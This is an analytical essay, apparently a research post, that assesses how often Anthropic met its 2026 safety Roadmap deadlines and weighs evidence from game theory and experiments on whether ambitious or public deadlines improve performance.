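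The shortfall in testing is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in February that it had done only limited exercises and would need more before it could call its arguments thoroughly tested. Eight months later, it had done less testing than it had planned. It didn't blame a lack of time or staff, so we can't tell whether this was the kind of failure the pledge was meant to prevent.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic announced that it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It kept the promise to update the public Constitution. In the Roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate research, but the alignment section no longer has a target date.

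### How often was Anthropic on time?

Anthropic's on-time rate depends on what we count as on time, so the table uses three rules. The first requires the full original scope by the original date. The second accepts a new date if Anthropic announced it before the old one arrived. The third accepts Anthropic's own judgment of whether it met the goal.

| Item | Original date, full scope | Revised date, full scope | Anthropic's verdict |
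|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-retention report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-retention follow-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy roadmap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme-security study, phase 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provable-inference prototype | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Claude's Constitution | No | No | Retired |
| **Total** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **6 of 8 (75%)** | **7 of 8 (88%)** |

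Since Anthropic retired the Constitution goal without calling it a failure, the company could even claim seven out of seven.

Several entries are judgement calls about wording. Accepting the inference prototype would raise the first total to six. Rejecting the policy roadmap for its American focus and the red-teaming result for leaving out chemical weapons would instead lower it to three. The strict rate could therefore be anywhere from 38 to 75 percent.

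Counting the red-teaming goal also makes Anthropic's success rate look too high. That goal isn't due until 1 January 2027 and counts only because Anthropic finished it early, while two other goals with the same deadline don't count yet because they are still open. Among the seven items whose dates have passed, Anthropic met four by the strict rule (57 percent), five by the revised date (71 percent) and six by its own verdict (86 percent).

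Anthropic did better on documents and decisions than on technical results. Five of the eight items required it only to write, choose or announce something: the moonshot launch, the two data-retention items, the policy roadmap and phase 1 of the security study. It met four of these by the original date and the fifth by the revised one. The other three required a working system or a sustained change in practice, and only the red-teaming goal clearly passed the strict test. The wider industry shows the same pattern, though three goals are far too few to estimate a success rate.

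### What the confidence labels add

The high-confidence deadlines, for the moonshot launch and the data-retention report, were not aggressive, so meeting them is weak evidence about whether aggressive deadlines work. The deadlines most likely to count as aggressive are those for the two moderate-confidence goals. Anthropic finished one of these goals almost three months early and retired the other after its deadline.

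Even the early finish may not have been due to the deadline. Research can fail however much time a team has, and once the red-teaming method worked, the January date may have put no pressure on anyone. Anthropic has not said whether the deadline made the team work faster.

Anthropic seems to have misjudged which part of the Constitution goal was more likely to fall short. It had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability, and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. It reports that interpretability became an important part of its assessments, while the testing of its safety arguments, which seems to belong to the high-confidence group, fell short. This one case can't show that Anthropic is badly calibrated, because testing that would require dozens of goals.

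### What outsiders can't check

Anyone can read the policy framework and see that Anthropic published it on time. The data-retention report is internal, so outsiders have only the company's word that it exists and is comprehensive. They also can't inspect the security prototypes or rerun the red-teaming comparison.

Anthropic has redacted parts of the public Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The second reason is a good one, since a detailed list of unfinished security work would help a thief. But the redactions mean that Anthropic could change or miss a hidden part of a goal without the public noticing.

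Anthropic shares the full Roadmap with its board, all its full-time employees and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. This makes it harder to misreport progress, because an engineer who knows that a prototype doesn't work can notice if the company announces that it does. In March 2026 Anthropic also published an expanded policy for employees to report possible breaches of its safety framework. But the Roadmap's goals are not binding, so missing one may not count as a breach.

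The Roadmap does not require outside grading. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every few months, get more scrutiny. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned one report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. In version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic plans to have an outside expert review reports on much of the Roadmap's work, but only once models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. By then it would be late to learn that a safeguard was weaker than Anthropic had claimed.

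Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". An outside evaluator could check most of these claims without publishing anything useful to attackers, but would need to see the full Roadmap, including the original wording and redacted details, and the evidence that the work was done.

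### The goals still open

As of 24 November 2026, the newest entries in the Roadmap's log were those of 19 October, when Anthropic closed four items and added two policy goals. It had promised a new policy goal on 8 July, so the Roadmap had gone more than three months without one. Five goals remain open:

- **15 December 2026:** a policy proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.
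- **1 January 2027:** a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.
- **1 January 2027:** progress towards "eyes on everything", which means keeping central records of all critical AI development at Anthropic and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- **15 January 2027:** the framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation in its place.
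- **1 July 2027:** "Leveling up across the board", the broad programme of security improvements.

Anthropic has already published some thoughts on the two policy subjects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. He called the essay an "early outline". Anthropic might later decide that it fulfils one of the goals, much as it credited the June framework after the fact. If so, readers could check whether the essay answers the questions about funding, access and independence.

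It will be harder to tell whether Anthropic has met the two goals due on 1 January. It promised "effective" investigations without a public measure of effectiveness, and it promised only to move "toward" monitoring everything. A company could truthfully claim to have met either goal after modest progress.

In October, Anthropic made the July security goal more demanding by adding the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms, without changing the date. On the same day, it reported that it had left physical security work out of the extreme-security study, though the two projects protect different places.

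At the end of November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported. It also delayed training its next frontier model from November to January. These steps may help Anthropic meet its remaining goals. But we can't tell from the number of fixes how much of the July goal is complete, because one item on Anthropic's list could require thousands of small fixes or a single new building.

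### Why Anthropic set no new date for data retention

In May, Anthropic declined to set a new goal for data retention, but said it was starting a major project to improve its practices for certain future models and would explain its thinking publicly. It gave no date for either because it believed that "other internal processes" already put enough pressure on the work.

This reason makes sense if a deadline is only meant to make people inside the company act. For example, if a model launch had to wait for new retention rules, that would speed up the work without a public date. Anthropic has not said whether this is one of the processes it meant.

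But a public date also lets outsiders see whether the company did the work on time, and Anthropic doesn't address this in its explanation. If the project stalls, outsiders will have no missed deadline to point to. The decision also suggests that Anthropic sets public deadlines for work it thinks would otherwise be put off for something more urgent.

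## Why would a company set a deadline it may well miss?

Many safety goals depend on people in departments that don't report to each other. In its Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes stating such goals in public will help these people coordinate and put the work first. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of the policy behind the Roadmap, thinks this approach works, and works best when the goals are ambitious. A company that sets ambitious goals will sometimes miss them.

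### Karnofsky's argument for public goals

Karnofsky's main example is the defence against jailbreaks. Researchers can build a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, but engineers on other teams have to fit it into the company's products and keep it cheap to run. Someone has to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and decide who gets an exemption. Partner companies that offer the same models have to run it too. Most of these people are busy with other things, and some doubt the danger. If each decides alone how much the work matters, some will neglect it and leave gaps in the defence.

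When a company's leaders support a public goal, everyone on staff knows about it and knows that their colleagues do too. If an engineer then wants to postpone a classifier update to help a product launch, colleagues will object that the delay endangers the goal, and if they can't agree, someone will take the dispute to a manager. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy influenced the company mostly through this kind of friction, even though the policy could also have stopped the company from training new models.

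Missing a goal also embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders, and counts in performance reviews. Karnofsky admits that these penalties are a weaker threat than a halt to training, and says that people at Anthropic have debated whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments. He is fairly optimistic because the new goals are more specific and realistic, but he says he can't be confident.

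He sets three conditions for a good goal. It should be ambitious, or people will meet it without changing anything. It should be achievable, because an impossible goal tempts people to waste effort on long shots or to persuade themselves that the risk is lower than it is. And it should be robustly beneficial, meaning the company will still be glad it did the work if circumstances change. For example, Anthropic might spend a year making its models very hard to jailbreak on a few topics, then wish it had protected them moderately well on many.

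Karnofsky bases these conditions on what he saw at Anthropic, where he thinks the ASL-3 rules led to stronger jailbreak defences but the ASL-4 rules required more than the company could achieve. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record.

This argument supports ambitious goals, but only partly supports deadlines that a company is likely to miss. While drafting the Roadmap, Anthropic asked the people needed to meet each goal whether they thought it was doable. In the published version, Anthropic writes that it "hope[s] and expect[s]" to meet its targets on time or early. Karnofsky's comparison implies more misses than Anthropic says it expects, because runners who try for a personal record usually fail.

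### Pressure from a blocked release

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, described a stronger kind of pressure in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Under Anthropic's if-then commitments at the time, late safety work could hold up a release, which Joseph said put the safety teams under the same pressure as the product teams. He also liked that the commitments required results. A team could not meet them by spending a certain amount of money or showing that it had tried.

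But a company that feels too much pressure from a blocked release can remove the block. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the objection that companies might eventually drop such policies, and less than two years later Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Missing a Roadmap goal doesn't block a release, so Anthropic has less reason to abandon the Roadmap when a goal becomes inconvenient.

### How hard should the date be?

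Tightening a deadline should help only up to a point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a safety task takes a team 12 weeks on average, or 10 weeks if the team works harder. In both cases the time follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of two weeks, so about two-thirds of such tasks would finish within two weeks of the average.

For a deadline of *D* weeks, the chance of finishing on time is Φ((*D* − 12)/2) without the extra effort and Φ((*D* − 10)/2) with it, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The team's incentive to work harder is the difference between these two chances.

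| Deadline | On time without extra effort | On time with extra effort | Gain from effort | Chance of a miss despite the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 points | 0.1% |
| 13 weeks | 69% | 93% | 24 points | 7% |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 84% | 34 points | 16% |
| 11 weeks | 31% | 69% | 38 points | 31% |
| 10 weeks | 16% | 50% | 34 points | 50% |
| 9 weeks | 7% | 31% | 24 points | 69% |
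| 6 weeks | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2 points | 97.7% |

Working harder makes little difference with a 16-week deadline, which the team will almost certainly meet anyway, or a six-week deadline, which it will almost certainly miss. It makes the most difference with an 11-week deadline, halfway between the two averages. But even a team that works harder will miss that deadline 31 percent of the time. A company that wants the most effort from its staff may therefore choose a date it could well miss.

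If the company also cares about its record, it should probably allow 12 weeks. The chance of a miss then drops from 31 to 16 percent, while the gain from effort falls only from 38 to 34 points. A 10-week deadline gives the team the same reason to work harder as a 12-week one, but the team will miss it half the time.

Some management guides, such as O'Reilly's *An Extremely Short History of OKRs*, advise teams to choose results they have only a 50/50 chance of achieving. In this example, a deadline with even odds is 10 weeks if the estimate assumes extra effort and 12 weeks if it doesn't. A company that promises a date with "even odds" should therefore say how hard it expects people to work.

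The calculation assumes that the penalty is the same whether the team is a day late or two months late. If the penalty instead grows with every week of delay, extra effort reduces it even when the team can't meet the deadline. Under a six-week deadline, the extra effort reduces the expected delay by about two weeks, compared with one week under an 11-week deadline. A manager who penalized every late week could therefore get more effort by setting an impossible deadline, provided that staff took it seriously. Public deadlines probably fall between these two cases, because outsiders notice first whether a company was late but also care whether it was late by a week or a year.

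Deadlines have less effect on research than on most engineering because research is less predictable. If the standard deviation of the completion time is six weeks, effort still makes the most difference with an 11-week deadline, but working harder raises the chance of meeting it by only 13 percentage points. A team that works hard will still miss it 43 percent of the time. A company that sets the same kind of deadline for alignment research as for a software upgrade should expect less extra effort and more misses.

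Some studies of software teams have found that pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014), in *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development*, called this pattern widely accepted but warned that research on time pressure often has contradictory results.

### Austin's case for deadlines that people often miss

The team in this example can only choose how hard to work, but real teams can also cut corners. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes developers who were late with software for a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but by then their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

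Managers often try to prevent such shortcuts by allowing more time. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, Austin (2001) argued that managers can sometimes do better by setting deadlines so aggressive that people often miss them. If lateness is common, it carries little stigma, so developers have less reason to hide their problems.

Austin used game theory to show when this works. Two developers, here called Ana and Ben, compete for their manager's approval. Each gets a deadline that is unrealistic with probability *p*, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can either ask for more time and do the job well or meet the deadline by taking a shortcut the manager won't detect.

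A developer who asks for more time loses *C* in career prospects, but only if the other appears to be on time. Shortcuts hurt both developers because bad software damages the company's reputation. Each loses *Q*₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and *Q*₂ if both do. Austin assumed that *C* is greater than *Q*₂ and *Q*₂ is greater than *Q*₁, so being the only one to ask for more time is worse for a developer than both taking shortcuts.

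Suppose Ana has an unrealistic deadline and trusts Ben to be honest about his. If she asks for more time, she will look bad only if Ben's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*. Honesty therefore costs her (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and a shortcut costs her *Q*₁. She does at least as well by being honest when

(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q*₁, or *p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁/*C*.

If *C* is 4 and *Q*₁ is 2, the threshold is one-half. When 20 percent of deadlines are unrealistic, Ana loses 3.2 by asking for more time and 2 by taking a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. When 75 percent are unrealistic, she loses only 1 by asking for more time, so she asks.

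Below the threshold, tighter deadlines make things worse, because the team takes a shortcut whenever a deadline is unrealistic. The 11-week deadline in the earlier example could fall in this range, since even a hard-working team has a 31 percent chance of being unable to meet it. So the deadline that most encourages a team to work hard could also encourage it to hide unfinished work.

A high *p* doesn't guarantee honesty either. If Ana expects Ben to hide his delays, she will be the only one who looks late, and a shortcut is again her better choice. Austin's policy works only if developers also trust each other to report delays.

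### Does it work in experiments?

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested Austin's prediction in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*. Students at a German university played in pairs and lost money whenever they incurred one of the penalties. The researchers set *C* at 4 and *Q*₁ at 2, so shortcuts should have disappeared once at least half of the deadlines were unrealistic.

In the first experiment, 48 students simply chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. Students who faced an unrealistic deadline reported the delay 25 percent of the time when 40 percent of deadlines were unrealistic, and 79 percent of the time when 90 percent were. In the second experiment, 124 students worked on small web-programming tasks, and the share of honest reports rose less, from 43 to 60 percent. Many students still took shortcuts when the share of unrealistic deadlines was well above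 the threshold.

A company should care more about the total number of shortcuts than about the rate per unrealistic deadline, because more unrealistic deadlines create more occasions to take one. As pressure rose from its lowest to its highest level, the share of all assignments that ended in a shortcut fell from 30 to 19 percent in the first experiment but rose from 26 to 36 percent in the second, according to Basten and colleagues' counts. The students in the second experiment, who had real tasks, were more honest about each unrealistic deadline, but they faced so many more of them that they took more shortcuts overall.

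### Does it work when the date is public?

Austin's model describes a manager and two employees. Some of its assumptions fit a public safety deadline, but others don't.

Hidden shortcuts are even harder for outsiders to spot than for a manager, so the temptation to cut corners is at least as strong under a public deadline as under an internal one.

The stigma of lateness may not fade in the same way for a company. The manager in Austin's model sets the deadlines and knows that many are unrealistic, but journalists and lawmakers don't know how hard a company's deadlines were. They may compare the company with rivals that set easier deadlines or none. If they eventually stop caring when the company misses a deadline, it may be because they no longer believe the deadlines it sets.

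Another difference is that Ana and Ben both suffer when the software fails, whereas much of the harm from a failure of a company's safeguards may fall on the public, perhaps years after the staff who cut corners have left. That makes *Q*₁ small compared with *C*. If *Q*₁ is a tenth of *C*, 90 percent of deadlines would have to be unrealistic before honesty was the better choice, and few companies could plan their work on that basis.

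Even inside a company, managers would struggle to find the right level of pressure. *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) says Austin's analysis is interesting but has no apparent practical use, because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties or of *p*. Basten and colleagues add that the model is less likely to apply where developers work closely together. If Ana and Ben worked that way, they would know about each other's deadlines.

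Austin's argument also conflicts with Karnofsky's. Karnofsky relies on embarrassment and performance reviews to make people work harder, while Austin wants to reduce the penalty for lateness so that people will admit to it. A company could combine the two by accepting public embarrassment for missed dates but protecting staff who warn of delays early. That would remove some of the pressure Karnofsky wants, but managers would hear about problems while they still had time to fix them.

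### Goals that staff may miss

Google tells its staff in advance which goals they must meet (committed objectives) and which they may miss (aspirational objectives), according to internal guidance reprinted in What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*. The company uses Objectives and Key Results (OKRs), a system in which an objective states what a team wants to achieve and the key results are measurable steps towards it. Google usually grades each objective from 0 to 1.

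Google expects a score of 1 on a committed objective, and teams must rearrange their other work to achieve it. A team that can't credibly promise to deliver has to tell its managers promptly. If it still misses the date, it must hold a postmortem, a review of what went wrong that is not meant as punishment.

An aspirational objective is something Google wants but doesn't yet know how to achieve or where to find the resources for. Google expects these objectives to score 0.7 on average, with individual scores varying widely. It keeps them on a team's list until someone completes them, because dropping one for lack of progress could hide a lasting staff shortage or a problem nobody understands.

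A score of 0.7 measures how much of the planned work was done, not the chance of success. Google's *Set goals with OKRs* gives the example of a team that planned six features, launched three and scored 0.5. A team could average 0.7 by completing seven of its ten goals, or by doing seven-tenths of the work on each and completing none. Partial success may be worth less in safety than in product development, because if a company secures only seven of the ten ways into its network, a thief can still use the other three.

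If a team mistakes a committed objective for an aspirational one, it may not change its other priorities to meet it. If managers treat an aspirational objective as committed, a team that sees no way to deliver becomes defensive, and people may leave committed work to help with it.

Google also warns against treating OKR scores as employee evaluations, whereas Karnofsky expects performance reviews to reflect missed goals. His approach suits committed objectives better than aspirational ones, because staff who are penalised for missing aspirational goals will learn to propose easier ones. Google already watches for this, and suspects that teams are hoarding staff or not pushing themselves if they meet all their goals with people to spare.

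Anthropic puts all its Roadmap goals in one non-binding category, whether they require a policy paper or a year of security work. If it labelled the policy paper as committed and the security work as aspirational, readers would know that a late policy paper needed more explaining than late security work.

### A target that outsiders read as a forecast

When Google calls its OKRs public, it means that everyone in the company can see them. It advises teams that depend on another team's stretch goals to expect about 70 percent of them. People outside an AI company seldom get such advice, so when they see a date, they may reasonably assume that the company expects to meet it.

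Birch, the invented company, promised to have a monitor running by 30 June and privately gave itself an even chance. Suppose a lawmaker reads the promise and puts off a bill requiring such monitors because she thinks Birch will have one by July anyway. Birch chose the date to motivate its engineers and may never have thought about the lawmaker, but its promise has led her to think it is much more likely to meet the deadline than its own managers do.

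The wording can make this worse. The Roadmap's goals are non-binding, but Anthropic often phrases them as "we will" statements, such as "We will develop a prototype by September 30, 2026". Readers who see only that sentence will take it as a promise.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's earlier if-then commitments. Karnofsky valued them mainly for the work they would prompt inside the company. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that for outsiders, the main point was to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to keep its word even when that hurt the company, or at least admit that it hadn't. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

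### Publishing the target and the estimate

A company can avoid misleading people by publishing both its target date and an honest estimate of when it will finish. Austin recommended a similar separation inside companies. According to INFORMS's summary of his advice, managers should add time to developers' estimates when planning and subtract time when setting deadlines.

For the task in the earlier example, a company could announce that it is aiming for week 11 and that, with the effort it plans, it has a 69 percent chance of finishing by then and a 93 percent chance of finishing by week 13. Its engineers would still work towards week 11, while a lawmaker or customer who needed a more certain date could plan around week 13. The confidence labels on some of Anthropic's goals do part of this, but they don't include a later date by which the company is more likely to finish.

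One objection is that the estimate may become the real target. If staff know that the company expects to finish by week 13, they may stop worrying about week 11. Basten and colleagues note that developers who know the real estimates may use up any spare time by working more slowly or adding features nobody needs. In the example, if week 13 becomes the date that matters, the gain from extra effort falls from 38 to 24 percentage points. The estimate would also be wrong, because it was based on the extra effort. Without that effort, the chance of finishing by week 13 is only 69 percent.

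Publishing the odds may also weaken the penalty for missing the target. A company that gave itself a 31 percent chance of being late has less reason to be embarrassed when it is, and Karnofsky's argument depends partly on that embarrassment.

These objections are strongest where staff don't already know the estimate. But managers usually need the people doing the work to help estimate how long it will take, as Anthropic did when it asked whether its goals were doable. Engineers learn little from the publication of an estimate they helped produce, though outsiders learn a lot. A manager who wants to keep the estimate from the engineers as well has to let them believe the target is more realistic than it is, and they may stop believing the manager's dates after a few misses.

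A company can also keep some pressure on the earlier date. Even after saying that week 13 is more realistic, it could promise to publish an explanation if it hasn't finished by week 11. Staff would then have a reason to aim for week 11, and outsiders would learn about a delay two weeks before the date they had planned around.

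## Do ambitious deadlines get more done?

The main evidence from inside an AI company is Karnofsky's comparison of how Anthropic prepared for ASL-3 and ASL-4. Psychologists and management researchers have tested ambitious goals and deadlines in experiments, with mixed results.

### Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3 and ASL-4

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without something like the ASL-3 rules. He says pressure from those rules was largely why researchers prioritised developing better classifiers. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer also met regularly with staff in many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the defence.

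ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model weights, with mixed results. Staff disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by technically skilled employees with authorised access. Karnofsky considers protection against such insiders unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He thinks Anthropic probably met the easier version of the standard, which excluded them, even without its main new measure, a limit on how much data can leave the network. The policy pushed Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, but he worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures and neglected many small, dull improvements.

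For ASL-4, staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or nearly pausing it. He says the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Anthropic could try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

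These cases fit Karnofsky's view that targets should be ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak target was clear and turned out to be reachable, the security target was ambiguous, and the ASL-4 targets looked impossible. But the ASL-4 targets were also further away and less well defined. People often work harder as a deadline approaches, so the urgency might have returned later, and a team can't hurry towards a standard that nobody has written down. Separating these explanations would require a case where the target was distant but reachable, or close but impossible, and Anthropic's history includes neither.

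Karnofsky also had a stake in the comparison. He had pushed to replace the old policy for about a year, and his account that impossible requirements reduced people's urgency supports replacing it. He is more believable because he also says things that are less convenient for him. He takes part of the blame for the old design, and he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got. Still, these are his impressions, and outsiders have no staffing or spending figures to check them against.

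ASL-3 was also an if-then commitment, so its success is weaker evidence for the Roadmap's calendar dates, which can't hold up a release.

### Difficult goals and complex tasks

The best-known research on goals comes from the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. Their reviews found that people with a specific, challenging goal do better than people told only to do their best. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, accept this for well-structured tasks but cite earlier studies in which the benefit shrank as the task became more complex.

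On a simple task, such as packing boxes, people already know what to do, so more effort produces more boxes. On a complex task, they also have to find a good method. A difficult goal may lead them to switch methods before they learn whether the first one works, and they can end up doing worse than if they had tried fewer methods.

Gary and colleagues tested the effect of very difficult goals using a computer simulation of an airline, People Express. Players decide how many aircraft to order, how many people to hire, what fares to charge, how much to spend on marketing and which services to offer. If they add aircraft faster than they can train staff, service gets worse, customers leave and the airline may go bankrupt. The consequences often appear late, so players can't easily tell which decision caused them.

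In the first experiment, 134 managers on an executive MBA course played in teams, and 39 teams produced usable results. In the second, 59 students played alone and earned bonuses for hitting yearly and final targets. Each team or student ran the airline three times, for ten simulated years each. The researchers randomly gave about half the players a moderate goal and the rest a stretch goal, one beyond what people would expect to achieve with their present methods and effort, and compared profits in the last run. For the managers, the moderate goal was $60 million in total profit by the end of year ten and the stretch goal was $315 million.

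| Group | Median profit | Mean profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, moderate goal | $112–120 million | $112–120 million | $113 million |
| Managers, stretch goal | $6 million | $144 million | $219 million |
| Students, moderate goal | $138 million | $149 million | $115 million |
| Students, stretch goal | $185 million | $362 million | $527 million |

(The first row gives ranges because Gary and colleagues appear to have swapped the mean and the median for that group.)

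The stretch goals made results much more uneven. A few players did extremely well, while others ended up near bankruptcy. Half the manager teams with a stretch goal made $6 million or less, although stretch-goal teams had a higher mean than moderate-goal teams. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in the mean or the median. But each group had only about 20 to 30 results, so the researchers could have missed a real improvement. The students with stretch goals did have a higher mean and median.

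Gary and colleagues set the stretch goals at a level that the top tenth of players had reached in pilot tests, where players were simply told to do their best. Only 19 percent of the manager teams and 13 percent of the students reached or nearly reached these goals, so the stretch goals may have done little to increase the number of outstanding results.

The students also rated how committed they were to their goals, from 0 to 10. Before the first run, students with moderate and stretch goals gave similar ratings (5.8 and 5.4). Before the third run, commitment had risen slightly to 6.1 among those with moderate goals and fallen to 4.0 among those with stretch goals. The further students had fallen short, the less committed they became. Those with stretch goals also said they were willing to take more risks, and they made large changes to their decisions more often.

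This resembles what Karnofsky saw with ASL-4, where people considered long shots or settled for gradual progress and hoped the requirement wouldn't end up constraining them. The experiment makes his explanation more plausible because the harder goal was assigned at random and the simulated airline was otherwise the same for everyone.

The experiment is weaker evidence against aggressive deadlines in general, because it compared a hard goal with a very hard one. Half the pilot players had missed the "moderate" target, so a company with a similar goal would already be accepting a substantial chance of failure. The experiment suggests that a company gains little reliable benefit from targets it has a one-in-ten chance of meeting. It doesn't show whether a target with a 50 percent chance of success works better than one with a 95 percent chance, since no group had an easy goal.

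Whether uneven results are a problem depends on the work. Suppose ten teams each look for a better way to detect deception in AI models. If one succeeds, it can publish its method and the other nine can copy it, so ambitious goals may be worthwhile even if they lead most teams to fail. If ten companies try to secure their networks and only one succeeds, the other nine remain exposed. Gary and colleagues draw a similar contrast between venture capital, where one big success can pay for many losses, and a family whose wealth is mostly in one business.

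### Which organisations can use stretch goals

*The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) argued that the organisations most tempted by stretch goals are those least able to survive missing them. An organisation that is doing badly wants a dramatic recovery, but it has little money or confidence for experiments that may fail.

Three researchers from that group, See, Miller and Sitkin (2023), later reviewed the evidence for healthcare managers in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* They concluded that a stretch goal can be valuable only when an organisation has both strong recent performance and spare resources to devote to the goal. Otherwise, they wrote, such goals tend to demotivate people and do damage. Even so, about half the respondents to their national survey said their employer had set a stretch goal in the past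 year.

It isn't clear that AI companies meet both conditions. The largest have grown quickly and raised enormous sums, but they may still lack spare staff. Anthropic postponed its extreme-security study because it wanted the people and resources for other security work, which suggests that it had few to spare. A company that is winning customers may also have a poor record of finishing safety projects, and it isn't obvious which kind of performance should count. If it's the safety record, the companies furthest behind would be the most tempted to announce a very ambitious target and the least likely to benefit from it.

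A review supports this theory, but nobody has tested it on AI companies. It still gives a practical reason to ask who will do the work before praising an ambitious deadline.

### Do deadlines stop people from procrastinating?

In an experiment on deadlines and procrastination, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) paid 60 people to correct the spelling and grammar of three computer-generated nonsense texts within three weeks. Participants earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines for the three texts, some could set their own, and some had only the final deadline.

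Many people chose to set themselves early deadlines, which helped somewhat. But people whom the experimenters gave evenly spaced deadlines did best. They also reported spending about 84 minutes on the work, compared with 70 for those who set their own deadlines and 51 for those with only a final one. The result suggested that people know they procrastinate but don't set themselves strict enough deadlines, so someone else should set them.

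Researchers repeated this experiment in 2024 with 120 people at a large public university in the United States and did not reproduce the original result. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) reports that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. The researchers doubled the pay and the penalty for lateness, and participants worked online, but the task was otherwise very similar.

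For the number of mistakes people found, a June 2024 draft of the replication reports an F-statistic of 19.1 in the original data and 0.2 in the replication data. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and it had to exceed about 3 to count as statistically significant.

In the original experiment, all 60 people submitted all three texts. In the replication, 51 of the 120 never submitted even the first. Some of them never logged in, while others corrected a page or more and didn't come back. People with evenly spaced deadlines submitted slightly fewer texts than the other participants.

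The draft also questioned the original data. In the replication, people who found many mistakes in one text usually found many in the others, as expected if some people read more carefully than others. In the original data, that correlation was weak and sometimes negative. The published abstract reports the failed replication but not this criticism. Whatever the explanation, the original study is no longer good evidence that imposed deadlines work.

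The replication could have missed a benefit smaller than the one the original study found, so it doesn't prove that deadlines are useless. The researchers recruited 40 people per group because they expected that to be enough to detect differences as large as the original ones.

Two other experiments, which the draft summarises, found that deadlines or interim targets can worsen performance. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) gave people tasks with no credit for partial or late work. Those with deadlines did worse, apparently because they put off starting, misjudged how hard the task was and ran out of time. (The draft uses "we argued" for this explanation, so it probably shares an author with Bisin and Hyndman's paper and the two aren't fully independent.) Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) found that people who had to meet intermediate targets performed significantly worse than people who had only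 the final goal.

These results cast doubt on the common advice to divide a long project into stages and set a deadline for each. But an AI company may have another reason to set interim deadlines. Even if they had motivated no one at OpenAI, outsiders could have used them to see early on whether the company was keeping its Superalignment pledge.

### How far away should a deadline be?

A distant deadline gives people more time to do a task, but also more time to forget it. In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) tested this by writing to 3,276 people in New Zealand. They asked each person to take a five-minute online survey and promised to give $10 to charity for each one completed. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third about a month, and a third set no deadline.

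| Deadline | Response rate | Responses in the first three days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 6.6% | 34 |
| One month | 5.5% | 21 |
| None | 8.3% | 41 |

Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline made people feel they could put off responding, and that many then forgot. The letters with no deadline got the most responses, and nearly half of those came within three days. People may have taken the lack of a deadline to mean that they should respond right away.

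The evidence for a difference between a week and a month is weak, however. One group gave 70 responses and the other 59, and a simple test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. Knowles and colleagues report a significant difference, but their method estimates the uncertainty from only three batches of letters, which is too few to be reliable. Chance is a less likely explanation for the advantage of no deadline over a month.

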